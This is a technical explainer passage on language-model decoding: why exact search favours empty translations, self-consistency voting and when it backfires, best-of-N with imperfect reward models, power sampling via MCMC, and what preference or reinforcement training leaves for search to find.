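If every token in a good 20-token translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.08%. If the model also assigns a 0.1% probability to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. The certainty rewards described earlier led to very short answers for the same reason.

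Researchers therefore separate search errors, where decoding misses the model's most probable text, from model errors, where the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) points out that search errors can hide model errors. The effect also appears without exact search. In an English-to-German test reported in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation quality peaked when beam search kept 10 candidates. With more, the translations became shorter than the human ones.

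In 2020, Eikema and Aziz argued that the mode, the single most probable output, is an inadequate guide to what a translation model has learned. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 2% and spreads the other 98% over thousands of sensible translations, none above 0.5%. The mode is then the empty translation, even though a random sample would be sensible 98% of the time.

### Voting over samples

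Voting avoids this problem because it adds up the probability of all the paths that lead to an answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2022 and called it "self-consistency". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known result, in which a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method still helps newer models. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics, university physics and programming. A consensus of eight samples beat a single sample in all nine combinations, by between 2 and 13 points. (Programs rarely match word for word, so for programming they picked a consensus answer by similarity.)

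Voting over more samples can lower accuracy on an individual question, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that accuracy always improves with more samples. If 7 is correct in the example above, a single sample is right 34% of the time, and adding votes brings accuracy towards zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls a question a "backfire" when a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than one sample. For the small models it tested, this happened on most hard science questions.

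Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time on 60 questions, where one wrong answer is more common, and 60% of the time on another 40. Sampling one answer per question gets 36 of the 100 right on average. Voting over many samples gets the first 60 wrong and the other 40 right, so accuracy rises from 36% to 40%.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the potential benefit for small models of voting only where it helps, using an ideal rule for choosing on each question whether to vote over five samples. This rule reached 109–174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23–30% of the computation. The estimate is an upper bound on the benefit because the rule uses information about which choice turns out better.

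*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two signals from a few samples, how strongly the samples agreed and how uncertain the model was about each token. Neither worked well for identifying the questions where voting would help.

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) give more weight to samples that are confident and reach the same answer by similar reasoning, to try to recover correct answers that would otherwise lose the vote. They note that confidence can still mislead when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers.

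### Best-of-N and the quality of the score

In best-of-N, drawing more candidates raises both the chance that at least one is correct and the chance that at least one scores too high because of a flaw in the scoring.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct and a reward model gives them 1 point. Another 55% are wrong and score 0. The remaining 5% are wrong in a way that the reward model finds impressive, and they score 2. Best-of-N then chooses a correct answer only if the samples include at least one correct answer and no impressive wrong one, which has a probability of

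0.95^N − 0.55^N

The table compares this with two checkers that only pass or fail an answer. The imperfect checker passes every correct answer and also the 5% of impressive wrong ones, while the reliable checker passes only correct answers. If several answers pass, the developer picks one at random.

| Samples | Flawed reward model | Imperfect checker | Reliable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
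| 4 | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 16 | 44% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 64 | 4% | 89% | Almost 100% |

When the reward model selects the answer, accuracy at first rises with the number of samples, because correct answers score higher than ordinary mistakes. It then falls, because a larger set of samples almost always contains a wrong answer that scores higher than every correct one. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves rise and fall in the same way.

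The imperfect checker is wrong about exactly the same answers, but accuracy levels off at 89% instead of collapsing because the wrong answers only tie with the correct ones. The success of a large search therefore depends most on whether any wrong answers, even rare ones, score higher than correct ones. A reward model that is wrong about 5% of answers can work well for choosing among four candidates but terribly for choosing among 64.

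A model's own probability can also serve as the score. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) states that continuations to which a base model assigns higher probability tend to be correct more often. In the two-token example, however, the most probable of many samples is almost always B-8, so drawing more samples lowers accuracy if 7 is correct.

### Power sampling

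Karan and Du proposed power sampling for language models as an alternative to reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a base model's existing output probabilities, a developer might get the same benefit by sharpening them directly, without training or an answer key.

Nobody can compute the power distribution for real text, because rescaling requires the sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, therefore approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which makes repeated random changes and accepts or rejects each one:

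1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the old and new versions, and decide whether to keep the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

If x is the old version and x' the new one, the chance of keeping the new version is

min(1, [p(x')^α × q(x given x')] / [p(x)^α × q(x' given x)])

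Here p is the model's probability for the text and q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other. When α is 4 and the new version is twice as probable as the old one, the p terms favour it by a factor of 16. The q terms correct for some versions being easier to propose than others. With enough steps, this procedure samples from the power distribution exactly.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, with an answer key.

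| Model and test | Sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
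| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming. Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These results are striking for a method that never checks an answer, but there are two reasons to discount them. More than 60% of each gain on MATH-500 came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. Reinforcement learning also made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, so for that model power sampling beat a training run that had gone badly.

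Later work made the method more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version up to ten times faster than the original. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel, copies the ones with high weights and drops the rest. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 tests and was 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by skipping stretches of text where the model's predictions are nearly certain and rewriting mainly around the points where they are uncertain.

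On harder problems the benefit largely disappears. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the original sampler on three base models with solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, a stronger baseline than the one in the table above. On MATH-500, power sampling beat it by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, there was no consistent gain:

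| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Each year has only 30 problems and greedy decoding had a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning is between 6 and 14 points in every row. Long solutions also caused problems for the sampler. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

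### Why power sampling works when it does

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the existing samplers don't reach the power distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, about 8 carried nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and the final set had only six distinct beginnings. They also found that the original sampler mostly accepts changes that raise the probability.

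If so, a cruder method that just keeps probable text should do about as well. They compared Power-SMC with best-of-N, which picked the answer with the highest average log probability per token under the model, and with a version that keeps the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely than any sampler had. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

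| Method | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GPQA | Instruct, MATH-500 | Instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 32.2% | 77.0% | 36.5% |
| Best-of-N with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 29.7% | 76.9% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned to match | Collapsed | Collapsed | 78.4% | 41.0% |

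The simple methods recovered most of the gain. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) also calls best-of-N a strong baseline. In its tests, though, raising probabilities to a power improved on the base model.

The fine-tuned version was best on the Instruct model. On the base model it gave answers that were far too short, just as exact search had given empty translations. Talwar and colleagues point out that the samplers avoid this problem because they don't reach their target. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, matching the target more closely gave worse results on mathematics than Power-SMC did.

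The same paper relates power sampling to preference training. If the reward for an answer is β(α − 1) times its log probability under the reference model, the solution formula from earlier gives exactly the power distribution. Raters' typicality bias also adds a multiple of this log probability to the reward, so it sharpens the model in the same way.

This helps when the model's most probable text tends to be correct, as in much of school and competition mathematics. But if a model assigns a misconception twice the probability of the truth, setting α to 4 raises the ratio to 16. The tests above cover mathematics, programming and multiple-choice science, and none was designed around popular misconceptions.

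### Scoring paths or scoring answers

Yang, Sun and Ma found that power sampling and voting, which both use only the model's own behaviour, often don't work well together. They took eight samples per question and weighted each vote by the power distribution with α at 4, instead of counting all votes equally.

| Test and model | One sample | Equal votes | Power-weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% |
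| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Physics, Nemotron-4B | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| Physics, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| Physics, Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% |

In programming, weighting the votes helped two of the models and hurt the third. Power-weighted votes did worse than equal votes in seven of the nine combinations, but they also did better than a single sample in seven.

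With α at 4, each sample's vote is weighted by the cube of the sample's probability. If one sample's log probability is 2 points higher than another's, its vote counts about 400 (e^6) times as much. One sample often decides such a vote, which removes most of the benefit of drawing eight.

Power weighting can make a correct sample more likely while causing a majority vote to pick the wrong answer. Suppose three paths, each with a 10% probability, lead to the correct answer, and one path with a 20% probability leads to a wrong answer. The other 50% is spread over hundreds of rare paths to other answers. The correct answer wins a plain vote by 30% to 20%. Squaring the path probabilities almost eliminates the rare paths and raises the correct answer's share to about 43%, but it raises the wrong answer's share to about 57%, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

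In one representative setting, Yang, Sun and Ma found that the average probability of a correct path rose from 43% to 46%, while the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 13 points to −7. Their remedy ranks the samples for each question by probability and limits how much extra weight the highest-ranked ones can get. It beat equal votes in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and was at most about a point worse in the other three.

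*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) instead applies the power to each answer's total probability. In the example at the start of this section, squaring the totals gives the answer 8 a 69% share, compared with 60% from squaring each path's probability. As the power grows, the method turns into voting.

The squared version is equivalent to drawing two independent answers and keeping them only if they agree. The chance that both are 8 is 0.54², or 29%, and the chance that they agree on any answer is 42%, so 69% of the agreeing pairs are 8. For long answers such as programs, two samples almost never match exactly. The method therefore writes several lines of reasoning and then a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable given every one of those lines.

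Arzhantsev and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than power sampling on mathematics and programming, and up to 38 times as fast. On mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare, voting was about as good. Like voting, the method favours the answer with the most support, even when that answer is wrong. If 7 is correct, squaring the totals lowers accuracy from 34% to 27%.

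### What training leaves for search to find

Search can only choose among answers that the model produces, so the loss of variety described earlier may reduce how much search improves accuracy. Comparing pass@k before and after training can measure this effect.

Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples for each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B and from a version that they had trained by reinforcement learning with an answer key. A third system, a "hybrid", ran both models together. It sampled from the base model unless the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case it took the trained model's token.

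| Attempts (k) | Base | Trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but by 256 attempts the base model had caught up. The larger Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern. A developer with a reliable checker and enough computation could therefore solve about as many of these problems without the training.

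Pass@256 can overstate a model's ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Some of the base model's late successes may be lucky guesses.

The results differ when there is no checker and the answer is chosen by voting. In a smaller run with 16 samples per problem, voting raised accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7% for the base model and from 19.3% to 25.8% for the trained model. The trained model gained about as much as the base model, even though its output was less varied. A vote over 16 samples from the base model was still less accurate than one sample from the trained model.

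The hybrid's results suggest why the base model's own scores cannot close the accuracy gap. The hybrid took the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, yet recovered about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Many of these tokens looked unremarkable. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's self-corrections, cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

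When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the hybrid. The base model could continue well from a good choice but did not reliably give that choice the highest probability. The trained model had learned these choices from an answer key, which is not available to a search for probable text.

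All of this evidence comes from training with correctness feedback, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training. The Olmo 3 results described earlier are more direct, because that family's training includes a DPO stage. Every version solved nearly all the GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, so the loss of variety did no visible harm, but harm would be hard to detect on such an easy test.

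The gains from search can be much smaller after a developer's full course of training. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, Power-SMC raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 32 points over ordinary sampling, but that of the Instruct version by only 4. Training had already produced most of the improvement that search could. However, the Instruct version went through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

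Preference training also changes which answers a search for probable text favours. The solution formula gives a trained model's log probability for an answer as the reference model's log probability plus r/β, minus a constant that depends only on the question. Beam search and power sampling therefore favour high reward as well as high probability under the reference model. Raising the trained model's probabilities to the power α multiplies the r/β term by α, which has the same effect on that term as training with a weaker penalty.

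In the earlier worked example, raters gave 0.5 points for correctness and 1.5 for an assured style, and training with β at 1 left the model 38% accurate. If each of its four kinds of answer were a single piece of text, power sampling with α at 2 would lower accuracy to about 20%, because the wrong but assured answer was already the most probable. Best-of-N search on the same model with a reliable checker would raise accuracy to nearly 100%, since more than a third of the model's answers are correct.
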